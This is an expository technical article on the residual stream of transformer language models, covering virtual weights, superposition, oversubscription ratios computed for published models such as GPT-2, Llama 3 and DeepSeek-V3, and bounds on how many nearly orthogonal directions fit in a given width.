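# Bandwidth limits of the residual stream in transformers

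## The residual stream and the claim that it is overloaded

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each token, a probability for every token that could come next. For each token it holds one vector, a list of numbers, to which every layer adds its results. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its length, the width *d*, is the same at every layer, and layers can pass results to later layers only through this stream.

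In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out that the parts of a transformer that add to the residual stream have, between them, many times more output dimensions than the stream has. They compared the stream's dimensions to bandwidth and expected demand for them to be very high. Whether the stream is overloaded depends on what the layers put into it and how much of that is there at any one moment.

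### How a layer reads and writes

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a width of 768, 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to the default GPT-2 configuration in Hugging Face's software library.

The token embedding is a matrix with one column of 768 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The stream starts as the current token's column plus a vector for its position. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, then a feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms the information at each token separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes these operations step by step.

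An attention head multiplies each token's 768-number stream vector by three 64 × 768 matrices to get a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far, divides the results by √64, and applies a softmax to get weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with those weights and multiplies the 64-number result by a 768 × 64 output matrix. The layer adds the product to the current token's stream. Everything the head brings over from other tokens therefore passes through 64 numbers, and its output always lies in the same 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional space.

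A neuron is narrower still, because it takes in only one direction of the stream and adds along only one direction. It has 768 input weights, one for each number in the stream. It multiplies each number by its weight, sums the products, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function that lets large positive values through and suppresses negative ones. The result is a single number, the activation. The neuron then multiplies its 768 output weights by the activation and adds the products to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, here 3,072.

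The field's words for these matrix multiplications are "reading" and "writing", and the shapes in GPT-2 small are as follows.

| Component | Reads the stream through | Numbers inside | Writes to the stream through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | – | – | 768 × 50,257 |
| One attention head | three matrices, each 64 × 768 | 64 | 768 × 64 |
| One neuron | 1 × 768 | 1 | 768 × 1 |
| One MLP layer | 3,072 × 768 | 3,072 | 768 × 3,072 |
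| Unembedding | 50,257 × 768 | – | – |

The unembedding comes last and turns the final stream into one score per vocabulary token. With $x^0$ for the embedded token and $L$ for the number of layers, the vector it reads is a plain sum:

$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h} \text{head}_{l,h} + \text{MLP}_{l}\Big)$$

### Axes and directions

Every component reads and writes through its own matrix, so nothing in the architecture ties a piece of information to a particular coordinate of the stream. Suppose we multiply every matrix that writes by a rotation $R$ of the 768-dimensional space, where $R^\top R = I$, and every matrix that reads by its inverse. Each reader then computes $W_{\text{read}}R^\top R\,W_{\text{write}} = W_{\text{read}}W_{\text{write}}$, as before, so the model's output stays the same even though the coordinates have changed. This does not hold for the activations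 inside an MLP layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each number separately and a rotation beforehand would change the result. For this reason, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word "neuron" for the units inside the MLP and does not use it for coordinates of the stream.

Trained models depart from the argument in that some coordinates of the stream stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280, and found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values on some token. Rotating the finished model at random barely changed its loss, though, and models trained with a random rotation between the stream and each layer performed as well as ordinary ones. By elimination, Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause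 was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested this in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent with momentum. They measured excess kurtosis, which should be near zero when no axis stands out. It passed 100 with Adam and stayed at about zero with gradient descent.

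The outlying coordinates look like a by-product of training that the model does not need. A measure of how full the stream is should therefore not change under rotation, so it should count directions and subspaces rather than coordinates.

### Virtual weights

The residual stream is a sum, and every component that reads from it begins with a linear step. Multiplying one component's output weights by a later component's input weights therefore gives the strength of the effective connection between them, without reference to the stream. Elhage and colleagues called this product a virtual weight. It can be computed for two components however many layers lie between them.

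Suppose a residual stream has width 3. Neuron A writes along (2, 0, 1), and a neuron in a later layer reads along (1, 3, −1), so their virtual weight is 2·1 + 0·3 + 1·(−1) = 1. Neuron B writes along (0, 1, 3), and its virtual weight to the same reader is 0 + 3 − 3 = 0. If A has activation 0.5 and B has activation 4, the stream holds (1, 0, 0.5) + (0, 4, 12) = (1, 4, 12.5). B's contribution is much larger than A's, but the reader computes 1 + 12 − 12.5 = 0.5, which is exactly A's activation, even though the two write directions share the third coordinate and are not orthogonal.

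Real models also apply layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each read by a factor that varies from token to token, so virtual weights are correct only up to that factor.

The width of the residual stream limits the possible connections between MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, the virtual weights from one MLP layer to a later one form a 3,072 × 3,072 table of about 9.4 million connections. This table is the product of a 3,072 × 768 matrix and a 768 × 3,072 matrix, so at most 768 of its rows can be linearly independent. Training therefore cannot set all the connections independently.

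### The argument of 2021

Once a layer has added something to the stream, it stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the stream's dimensions act as a kind of memory or bandwidth. They calculated that if each MLP layer has four neurons per stream dimension, the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the last 25. All communication from the earlier neurons to the later ones has to pass through one vector per token. They called such a vector, a narrow stage between two wider ones, a bottleneck activation, and expected it to be unusually hard to interpret. This was a main reason they preferred to study virtual weights.

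The paper makes the claim cautiously. The passage begins "It seems like we should expect" and supports the claim with arithmetic on matrix dimensions. The models analyzed have at most two layers and no MLPs, so they have no neurons. The paper links only one behaviour to the crowding, that some components seem to delete what others wrote, and it qualifies this link with "perhaps" and "hints".

The same few paragraphs also give reasons to think the stream has room to spare. A head of 64 or 128 dimensions occupies so little of a wide stream that two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. The paper also analyzes the embedding and unembedding matrices with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In wide models, both matrices were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions (the paper gives no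 percentage), leaving most of the stream free for other layers. The embeddings of tens of thousands of tokens thus take up only a small part of the stream, so the number of vectors written to it is a poor guide to how many dimensions they use.

The figure of 100 has a similar weakness, because it compares the number of neurons with the number of dimensions. Each neuron has a fixed output direction, and a neuron whose activation is near zero adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Having 100 neurons per dimension therefore does not necessarily mean that the stream carries 100 signals per dimension on any one token.

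### Features, superposition and interference

To say what the stream carries, researchers speak of features: properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French". There is no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three and stayed loosely attached to the one they worked with. What matters here is the common assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in the stream. If feature *i* has value $z_i$ and direction $a_i$, the stream is the sum of all the $z_i a_i$, and a reader that wants feature *i* takes the dot product with some reading direction $b_i$:

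$$b_i \cdot x = (b_i \cdot a_i)\,z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (b_i \cdot a_j)\,z_j$$

The first term is the signal. The second is interference, the contribution of other active features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, stress that the size of the interference depends on the overlap between one feature's reading direction and the *other* features' stored directions. Two stored directions can overlap heavily without interfering, as A and B did above. If B's output changes slightly, to (0, 1, 2.9), its virtual weight to the reader rises from 0 to 0.1. At activation 4, B then adds 0.4, and the reader gets 0.9 instead of 0.5.

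Interference can be avoided if and only if the features do not outnumber the dimensions. Reading *N* features perfectly would require the table of all products $b_i \cdot a_j$ to have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Such a table has *N* independent rows, but a table of dot products between *d*-dimensional vectors has at most *d*.

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey, uses a stricter definition, under which the directions must overlap and a single decoder must still recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The second condition matters because any number of directions can fit in a small space, whether or not the features can be recovered. The survey's smallest example stores two on-off features in one dimension by writing the first as +1 and the second as −1. A reader that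 keeps only positive values recovers the first feature, and one that keeps only negative values and flips their sign recovers the second. Both fail only when the two features occur together and cancel. If each occurs independently on 1 token in 100, that happens on 1 in 10,000, and each reader captures about 99% of its feature's variance. The best linear reader captures half of the variance, however rare the features are.

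Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two difficulties in reading a feature that shares space with another. The component reading it must stay inactive when only the other feature is present, which a nonlinearity handles easily. It must also give the right value when both are present, which is much harder. If each feature occurs with probability *p*, the easy case arises in proportion to *p* and the hard one in proportion to *p*², so rare features can share space with little error.

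### Storing and computing

The residual stream only adds vectors, so crowding there is a storage problem. An earlier layer has already computed the feature, and the model only needs to keep it recoverable until a later layer reads it. Gurnee and colleagues call this representational superposition and expect it in the queries, keys and values of attention heads too. In the MLP, the problem is computing features. For example, recognising "social" followed by "security" as a phrase takes a nonlinear step, which the neurons perform. If a model has more features to compute than neurons, each neuron must on average help compute several, and the nonlinearity adds interference that is harder to analyse. This is called computational superposition.

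In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. The straightforward method uses two neurons per input, one for each sign, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 inputs. When the inputs were sparse enough (mostly zero), the trained networks represented more features than they had neurons, with single neurons handling several inputs.

Computing with features appears to take much more width than storing them. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 theorem by Adler and Shavit about yes-or-no features, only a fixed number of which are active at a time. Storing *N* of these features takes a width that grows like log *N*. Computing *N* outputs, each indicating whether two particular inputs are both on, takes a width that grows at least like √(*N* log *N*), if the network has a fixed depth and precision and must be able to handle any choice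 of input pairs. Ignoring constants, *N* = 1 million gives a width of about 20 for storage and about 4,500 for computation. The bound covers a whole family of tasks, and one particular function may need far less.

This makes the 2021 ratio harder to interpret, because the ratio uses the number of neurons to measure demand on the stream. That count underestimates demand if each neuron helps compute many features, since the features then outnumber the neurons, and overestimates it if many neurons write much the same thing.

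### What "bandwidth" runs together

The word covers three different quantities. One is *N*, the number of directions that fit into *d* dimensions with little overlap. For a fixed tolerance on overlap, *N* grows exponentially with *d*. It is a geometric quantity and doesn't depend on how many of those directions the model uses.

Another is *k*, the number of features active on one token. Interference adds up over the active features, and Garg and colleagues use a simple bound on it. If feature values lie between −1 and 1 and every unwanted overlap is below ε/*k*, then *k* active features can shift a reading by at most ε. To keep the error below 0.1, overlaps must stay below 0.005 with 20 active features and below 0.0005 with 200. Tighter limits on overlap leave room for fewer directions, so at a fixed width, a larger *k* lowers the maximum *N*.

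The last is ε, the precision of a reading. It depends as much on the reader as on the stream. In the one-dimensional example, one kind of reader recovered 99% of the variance from the stored number, and another recovered 50% from the same number. Numerical precision also matters. Shi and colleagues point out that a finite width limits the number of distinguishable messages only if the range and resolution of the numbers are also fixed.

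The hundredfold ratio is only indirect evidence about *N*, because it is based on the number of neurons, not features. It provides no evidence about *k* or ε. Even if the stream has room for a million directions, readings from it can still be inaccurate when a few hundred directions are active on the same token.

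## Counting the writers in published models

Elhage and colleagues based their figure of 100 on a hypothetical 50-layer model and counted only its neurons. Developers publish the dimensions of many real models, so anyone can do the same calculation for those and include the attention heads.

### The oversubscription ratio

A neuron has one output dimension and a head of size $d_h$ has $d_h$ of them, so a layer with *m* neurons and *H* heads has $m + H d_h$. Multiplying by the number of layers *L* and dividing by the width *d* gives the oversubscription ratio:

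$$R = \frac{L\,(m + H d_h)}{d}$$

If the layers differ, the numerator is the sum over all of them. The formula leaves out the token embedding, which adds only one column of its matrix to the stream at each token.

In the classic design, each MLP layer has four neurons per stream dimension, so $m = 4d$, and the heads divide the stream's width between them, so $H d_h = d$. Each layer then has $5d$ output dimensions, and the ratio is $5L$. This gives 60 for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and 480 for GPT-3, which has 96.

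The ratio doesn't depend on the model's width. Doubling the width doubles the number of stream dimensions, but it also doubles the number of neurons and the combined size of the heads. The ratio changes only with the number of layers, or with the number of neurons and head outputs per stream dimension in each layer.

Width does affect the ratio if the number of weights is fixed. A classic layer has 4*d*² weights in its attention block and 8*d*² in its MLP, so a model with *P* weights in its layers has $P/12d^2$ layers and a ratio of $5P/12d^2$. GPT-3's layers hold about 174 billion weights at a width of 12,288. At twice that width, the same number of weights would make 24 layers, with a ratio of 120. A developer could therefore lower the ratio by building a wider, shallower model, but it would compute in fewer sequential steps.

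### Gated MLPs and larger heads

Newer models depart from the classic proportions in both terms of the sum. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives dimensions for models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all of which use gated MLPs. A gated neuron reads two directions of the stream instead of one. It passes one reading through a nonlinear function, multiplies the result by the other reading, and writes the product along a single output direction.

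A gated neuron has three sets of *d* weights where a classic neuron has two. With the same number of weights, a gated layer therefore has two thirds as many neurons, or about 2.7 per stream dimension. Meta used more, with 3.5 in the two smaller models and 3.25 in the largest. The heads' output dimensions still add up to the stream width, so each layer has 4.5 output dimensions per stream dimension in the smaller models and 4.25 in the largest. Across all layers, the ratio of output dimensions to stream dimensions is 144 for the 8B model (32 layers), 360 for the 70B model (80 layers) and 535.5 for the 405B model (126 layers). The largest model's stream is about 21 times as wide as GPT-2 small's, and its ratio is still almost nine times as high.

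Some recent models also make the heads larger than the width would suggest. Sebastian Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), describes Domyn Edge, a small model from October 2026. It has a width of 2,560, 32 heads per layer and 9,728 neurons per layer. In 24 of its 36 layers, the heads look back only 1,024 tokens and have 64 dimensions each, 2,048 in total. In the other 12 they attend to the whole text and have 256 dimensions each, 8,192 in total. The sum is

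$$R = \frac{36 \cdot 9{,}728 + 24 \cdot 2{,}048 + 12 \cdot 8{,}192}{2{,}560} = 194.4$$

Heads account for 57.6 of that. They would account for 36 if they divided the width between them.

In GPT-2 small, the heads of any one layer could each write to a separate subspace, because twelve heads of 64 dimensions fit in its 768-dimensional residual stream. The heads in Domyn Edge's 12 global layers are larger, so at most 10 of the 32 in each layer could do so.

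### Mixture-of-experts models

The count becomes ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the large open-weight models of 2026. In these models, a layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them to process each token, leaving the rest unused.

DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Its first three layers have ordinary MLPs with 18,432 neurons. Zhang and Su (2025) list the sizes for the other 58 in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*. Each of these layers has one shared expert, which runs on every token, and 256 routed experts, from which the router picks 8 for each token. Each expert has 2,048 neurons.

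Counting every expert, one of these layers has 257 × 2,048 = 526,336 neurons. The total for the model is

$$3 \cdot 18{,}432 + 58 \cdot 526{,}336 = 30{,}582{,}784$$

which is 4,267 times the width.

The experts that run on a given token have 9 × 2,048 = 18,432 neurons per layer. The ordinary MLPs in the first three layers are each the same size, so all 61 layers have the same number of active neurons. The total is 1,124,352, or about 157 times the width of the residual stream.

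DeepSeek-V3 also has 128 heads of 128 dimensions in each layer. Their 16,384 outputs are 2.3 times the width, and over 61 layers they add 139 to the ratio. The full ratio is therefore 4,406 if every expert is counted, with heads making up 3% of it, and 296 if only the active experts are counted, with heads making up 47%.

The two figures measure different things, so neither is the single correct one. The 4,406 reflects how many writing directions share the stream across all the text the model might process, so it applies to *N*, the number of directions that have to coexist. The 296 applies to *k*, because it limits how many numbers the layers add on a single token. By the first measure DeepSeek-V3 is eight times as oversubscribed as Llama 3 405B, and by the second it is a little over half as oversubscribed.

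The second figure also needs qualifying because the layer scales the routed experts' outputs. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it multiplies each chosen expert's output by a gating value, and the eight values sum to one. The stream therefore receives a weighted average of the eight outputs, plus the shared expert's output at full strength.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7, all released in the first half of 2026, use the same design, with 384 routed experts. Raschka lists 61 layers for them. A copy of the configuration on Hugging Face lists a width of 7,168, one shared expert, 2,048 neurons per expert, and an ordinary MLP of 18,432 neurons in the first layer only. Counting every expert, the number of neurons is 6,603 times the width.

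When a model's expert sizes are hard to find, its total number of weights $P$ still gives an upper bound on its number of neurons. Each gated neuron needs $3d$ weights, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream, so the number of neurons is at most $P/(3d^2)$ times the width. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which gives a bound of 4,353 times the width, within about 2% of the true figure. Only 37 billion weights act on any one token, so the active neurons number at most 240 times the width. The true figure is 157 times. This bound is looser because attention and the embeddings make up a larger share of the active weights.

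The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that the model has a width of 6,144 and about 753 billion weights. If its experts are gated, it has at most 6,650 times as many neurons as the width. Z.ai reports 40 billion active weights for this model family, so the number of neurons active on one token is at most about 350 times the width.

| Model | Width | Layers | Neurons per layer | Head outputs per layer | Ratio |
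|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 12 | 3,072 | 768 | 60 |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 96 | 49,152 | 12,288 | 480 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 32 | 14,336 | 4,096 | 144 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 80 | 28,672 | 8,192 | 360 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 126 | 53,248 | 16,384 | 535.5 |
| Domyn Edge | 2,560 | 36 | 9,728 | 2,048 or 8,192 | 194 |
| DeepSeek-V3, active experts | 7,168 | 61 | 18,432 | 16,384 | 296 |
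| DeepSeek-V3, all experts | 7,168 | 61 | 526,336 (first three: 18,432) | 16,384 | 4,406 |
| Kimi K2.5–K2.7, all experts | 7,168 | 61 | 788,480 (first: 18,432) | not counted | 6,603 (neurons only) |

### Layers that run more than once

In late 2026 a few developers began releasing models that run some of their layers repeatedly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November. Raschka's entry for it shows 78 distinct layers, of which layers 27 to 54 run twice, so each token passes through 106 layers. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes Z.ai's explanation that repeating layers with shared weights makes the network deeper without adding parameters. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018.

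*L* in the formula could now be 78 or 106, and the choice changes the ratio by 36%. A neuron's output weights are the same on both passes, so it writes along the same direction each time. Setting *L* to 78 therefore gives the number of distinct writing directions, while setting it to 106 gives the number of writes on each token.

Layers after the loop cannot tell the two passes apart. If a neuron has activation 2 on the first pass and 3 on the second, the stream ends up with 5 times its output direction, and a later reader sees only the 5. (GLM-5.4 also scales each pass with its own gate, which changes the two numbers but not the argument.)

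Other designs need a different count. Inkling 2 Mini, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, has 24 distinct layers and runs the middle 12 three times, for 48 in all. According to Raschka, all three passes start from the output of layer 6, and the second and third receive only a gated message from the pass before. A count based on 48 layers would therefore be too high, because what the first pass writes does not simply stay in the stream.

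### Writers before the middle, readers after it

The 2021 argument was about a vector in the middle of the model, with writers before it and readers after it. The ratio counts all the writers in the model and none of the readers, so it doesn't directly describe that situation.

A classic layer reads from the residual stream through 7*d* directions and writes to it through 5*d*, where *d* is the stream's width. The neurons read through 4*d* directions and the heads through 3*d* (*d* each for queries, keys and values). Halfway through GPT-3, 48 layers have written through 240*d* directions, and the remaining 48 will read through 336*d*.

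Gating doubles what the neurons read, but two other changes greatly reduce what the heads read. One is grouped-query attention, used in Llama 3, in which groups of heads share their keys and values. The 405B model has 128 sets of queries but only 8 sets of keys and values. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast language models can generate text, lists a head size of 128 for this model, so the keys and the values each read only 1,024 of the stream's 16,384 dimensions.

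DeepSeek-V3 goes further with multi-head latent attention, in which one matrix compresses the stream to 512 numbers and all 128 heads compute their keys and values from these. Another matrix compresses the stream to 1,536 numbers for the queries, and a third supplies 64 numbers for the part of the keys that encodes position. An attention block therefore reads at most 2,112 directions, compared with 49,152 for 128 separate heads of this size. The output matrix keeps its full size of 7,168 × 16,384. The router adds 256 reading directions, one for each expert it can choose.

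| Model | Cut after layer | Written before the cut (× width) | Read after the cut (× width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 | 30 | 42 |
| GPT-3 | 48 | 240 | 336 |
| Llama 3 405B | 63 | 268 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-V3, active experts | 30 | 146 | 170 |
| DeepSeek-V3, all experts | 30 | 2,059 | 4,563 |

Latent attention can also be a narrower bottleneck than the stream. Each attention block in DeepSeek-V3 compresses everything it brings over from another token into 512 numbers, about 7% of the stream's width. If all 128 heads attended only to the same earlier token, their combined output would lie in one 512-dimensional subspace. Heads usually attend to different tokens, so their combined output can cover more dimensions.

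In a model with a loop, the same layer can run both before and after a given point in the stream. Between the two passes of GLM-5.4, 54 layers have written to the stream and 52 layer runs are still to come, with 28 layers in both groups. Layer 27 can read on its second pass what layer 54 wrote on its first, which is impossible in an ordinary transformer.

### What the ratio leaves out

If the ratio is above 1, the writers cannot all have stream dimensions to themselves. In GPT-2 small, at most one output dimension in 60 could have its own stream dimension. But the ratio is a poor measure of how full the stream is, because it counts every output dimension as taking up separate space.

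The first difficulty is rank, the number of independent directions that a matrix can reach. Each MLP layer in Llama 3 405B has 53,248 neurons, but their output directions are vectors of 16,384 numbers, so at most 16,384 of them are linearly independent. An attention block or MLP layer can write to at most *d* dimensions, however many writers it has, so the ratio is at most 2*L*. That limit is 24 for GPT-2 small, 252 for Llama 3 405B and 122 for DeepSeek-V3, whether or not the idle experts are counted. These are upper bounds, and measurements are needed to find how many dimensions the layers use in practice.

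Several 2026 models lower the ceiling further by having the experts work in a compressed space. In one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which has a width of 4,096, the 512 routed experts read from and write to a vector of 1,024 numbers, which the layer then expands to the full width. The routed output can therefore occupy at most a quarter of the stream's dimensions, however many experts the layer has. Meta's 816-billion-parameter model of October 2026 compresses from 8,192 to 4,096 and has no shared expert, so none of its MLP layers can write to more than half of the stream's dimensions. Other designs instead change the number of dimensions in the stream by keeping four parallel streams.

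The ratio also counts neurons that are inactive on a given token. These are like the experts that a mixture-of-experts router skips, except that no router selects them. If, for illustration, a tenth of Llama 3 405B's neurons were active on a token, neurons would contribute 41 to the ratio instead of 409.5, and the total would fall from 535.5 to 167. The heads would still contribute 126, because a head's attention weights always sum to one and it always writes some average of the values, although that average can be small.

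Writers can also repeat or undo one another. If two neurons write along the same direction with activations 3 and 5, the ratio counts two output dimensions, but the stream holds only their sum, 8. A neuron that deletes what an earlier layer wrote, as Elhage and colleagues suspected some do, raises the ratio as much as any other neuron, even though it frees space in the stream.

The ratio is therefore an upper bound on how many independent numbers the layers add to the stream, and the actual load may be far lower. The ratio does not bound the number of features, because several features can share a neuron.

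The ratio also does not distinguish new information from processed information. An MLP layer computes its output from the vector in the stream at that token. It puts results into a form that later layers can read with a dot product, but it adds no information that the vector did not already determine. Information from other tokens arrives only through attention heads, which account for 126 of the 535.5 in Llama 3 405B's ratio.

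## Theory: how many nearly orthogonal directions fit

The components that write to the residual stream in a large model have to share its dimensions, but sharing does little harm if their directions are nearly orthogonal. If every direction has length 1 and each feature is read along its own direction, the interference from another active feature is that feature's value times the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

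A space of *d* dimensions holds at most *d* exactly orthogonal directions. It can hold more if the cosine of every pair only has to lie between −ε and ε, where ε is a small tolerance. For ε = 0.1, the angles lie between about 84° and 96°.

### Random directions

The simplest way to get nearly orthogonal directions is to pick them at random. If each coordinate is independently $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ with equal probability, every vector has length 1. The cosine of two such vectors is a sum of *d* terms, each equally likely to be $+1/d$ or $-1/d$. The sum has mean zero and variance $d \cdot 1/d^2 = 1/d$, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.036 for a width of 768, 0.016 for 4,096 and 0.009 for 12,288.

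A set of directions needs every pair to stay within the tolerance, though, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of vectors. *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product*, a post on the blog Longest path search, gives a short derivation of how many vectors are safe. Let *S* be the sum of *d* random signs, so that the cosine is $S/d$. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

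$$P(S > d\varepsilon) \le \frac{E[e^{\lambda S}]}{e^{\lambda d \varepsilon}} = \frac{(\cosh\lambda)^d}{e^{\lambda d\varepsilon}} \le e^{d(\lambda^2/2 - \lambda\varepsilon)}$$

The last expression is smallest at λ = ε, where it equals $e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. The same bound holds for large negative cosines, so one pair breaks the tolerance with probability at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among *m* vectors there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), which is $m(m-1)e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. This is below 1 whenever

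$$m \le e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

If the chance of failure is below 1, some draw must succeed, so a set of that size exists. With a tenth as many vectors, a single draw succeeds at least 99% of the time.

*Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits Kainen and Kůrková with discovering in 1993 that exponentially large sets of nearly orthogonal vectors exist.

| Width | Typical cosine | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
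|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.036 | 2 | 7 | 2,200 | 32 million |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 13 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 10⁴⁰ |
| 12,288 | 0.009 | 2,200 | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁵³ | 10¹²⁰ |

At a width of 768 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives only 7 directions, fewer than the 768 in an orthogonal basis. The tolerance is only 2.8 times the typical cosine at this width, and about one random pair in 180 exceeds it. A draw of 768 random vectors has about 295,000 pairs, so about 1,600 would exceed the tolerance. At a width of 12,288, the same tolerance is 11 times the typical cosine, and fewer than one random pair in 10²⁷ exceeds it.

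The exponential formula therefore gives more directions than an orthogonal basis only when $d\varepsilon^2$ is large enough. The tolerance must exceed about 0.19 for a width of 768, 0.09 for 4,096 and 0.055 for 12,288. Because the tolerance is squared, halving it reduces the count as much as dividing the width by four, so the formula gives the same count for a 768-dimensional stream at 0.2 and a 12,288-dimensional one at 0.05.

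### Limits on how small the overlaps can be

These counts show that sets of a certain size exist. Bounds from the other side show what no arrangement can achieve. Take *N* unit vectors in *d* dimensions and write their cosines in an *N* × *N* table, with ones on the diagonal. The table has at most *d* nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to *N*. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all squared entries, and it is smallest when the *d* eigenvalues are equal, at *N*/*d* each. The squared entries therefore sum to at least *N*²/*d*. Subtracting the *N* ones on the diagonal leaves a minimum for the total squared overlap, which Shi and colleagues state as

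$$\sum_{i \ne j} \cos^2\theta_{ij} \ \ge\ \frac{N(N-d)}{d}$$

Five directions spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon reach this minimum in the plane, with a total of 7.5.

The largest cosine cannot be smaller than the root mean square, and dividing by the number of pairs gives the Welch bound:

$$\max_{i\neq j}|\cos\theta_{ij}| \ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}}$$

Fitting *d* + 1 directions in *d* dimensions requires only a small overlap between them. With *N* = *d* + 1 the bound is 1/*d*, and the corners of a regular simplex (the triangle in two dimensions, the tetrahedron in three) reach it. So 769 directions fit in 768 dimensions with absolute cosines of 0.0013. As *N* grows, the bound rises and approaches the limit $1/\sqrt d$.

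For tolerances below $1/\sqrt d$, the Welch bound caps the number of directions. At a tolerance of 0.005, a 12,288-dimensional stream holds at most 17,736. The same cap applies when features are read along different directions from the ones they are stored in, as long as each reading direction has an inner product of 1 with its own feature's stored direction. This is because the matrix of inner products between reading and stored directions also has rank at most $d$.

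A set can reach the Welch bound only if every pair of its vectors has the same cosine, apart from sign. Such a set has at most *d*(*d* + 1)/2 members, because the symmetric matrices $xx^\top$ formed from its vectors *x* are linearly independent, and the space of symmetric *d* × *d* matrices has only *d*(*d* + 1)/2 dimensions. Three lines at 60° reach the limit of 3 in the plane, and the six long diagonals of an icosahedron reach the limit of 6 in three dimensions. For a width of 768, the limit is 295,296.

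Equal-angle sets also matter when there are only a few more directions than dimensions. *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes* considers *d* + *k* vectors in *d* dimensions, with *k* fixed and *d* large. It relates how small the largest overlap can be to equal-angle sets of the maximum size, *k*(*k* + 1)/2, in *k* dimensions, and finds the exact answer for *k* = 1, 2, 3, 7 and 23.

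For tolerances above $1/\sqrt d$ the basic Welch bound gives no cap, but a more general form does. Larsen and Nelson (2017), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, state it for any positive integer *j*:

$$\varepsilon^{2j} \ge \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{N}{\binom{d+j-1}{j}} - 1\right)$$

At a width of 768 and a tolerance of 0.1, setting *j* = 19 gives an upper bound of about 2 × 10³⁸ directions. This bound is weak, but much stronger than one based on surface area. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) calculated how many non-overlapping caps around the directions would fit on a sphere by area, and got about 10¹³⁴ for the same case. That method allows 10¹¹⁶ exactly orthogonal directions, although at most 768 can exist.

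The number of vectors that fit also depends on the sign of the allowed overlap. "Longest path search" points out that at most 2*d* vectors can have pairwise cosines of zero or less, and an orthogonal basis together with its negatives reaches this limit. If every cosine must be −ε or less, at most 1/ε + 1 vectors fit, whatever the dimension. The number can grow exponentially with *d* only if small positive overlaps are allowed. If readers ignore negative values, as in the example of two features stored in one dimension, the 2*d* arrangement causes no interference between features that occur one at a time.

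### Better arrangements than random ones

The union bound requires every pair in a random draw to be nearly orthogonal. Drawing extra vectors and removing one from each failing pair can give a much larger set. If we draw $M = \tfrac12 e^{d\varepsilon^2/2}$ vectors, the expected number of failing pairs is below $M^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2} = M/2$, so some draw has fewer than *M*/2 of them. Removing one vector from each failing pair leaves more than $\tfrac14 e^{d\varepsilon^2/2}$ vectors, with an exponent twice that of the union bound. At a width of 12,288 and a tolerance of 0.05, this guarantees at least 1.2 million directions, compared with 2,200 from the union bound. At a width of 768 and a tolerance of 0.1, however, it guarantees only 11.

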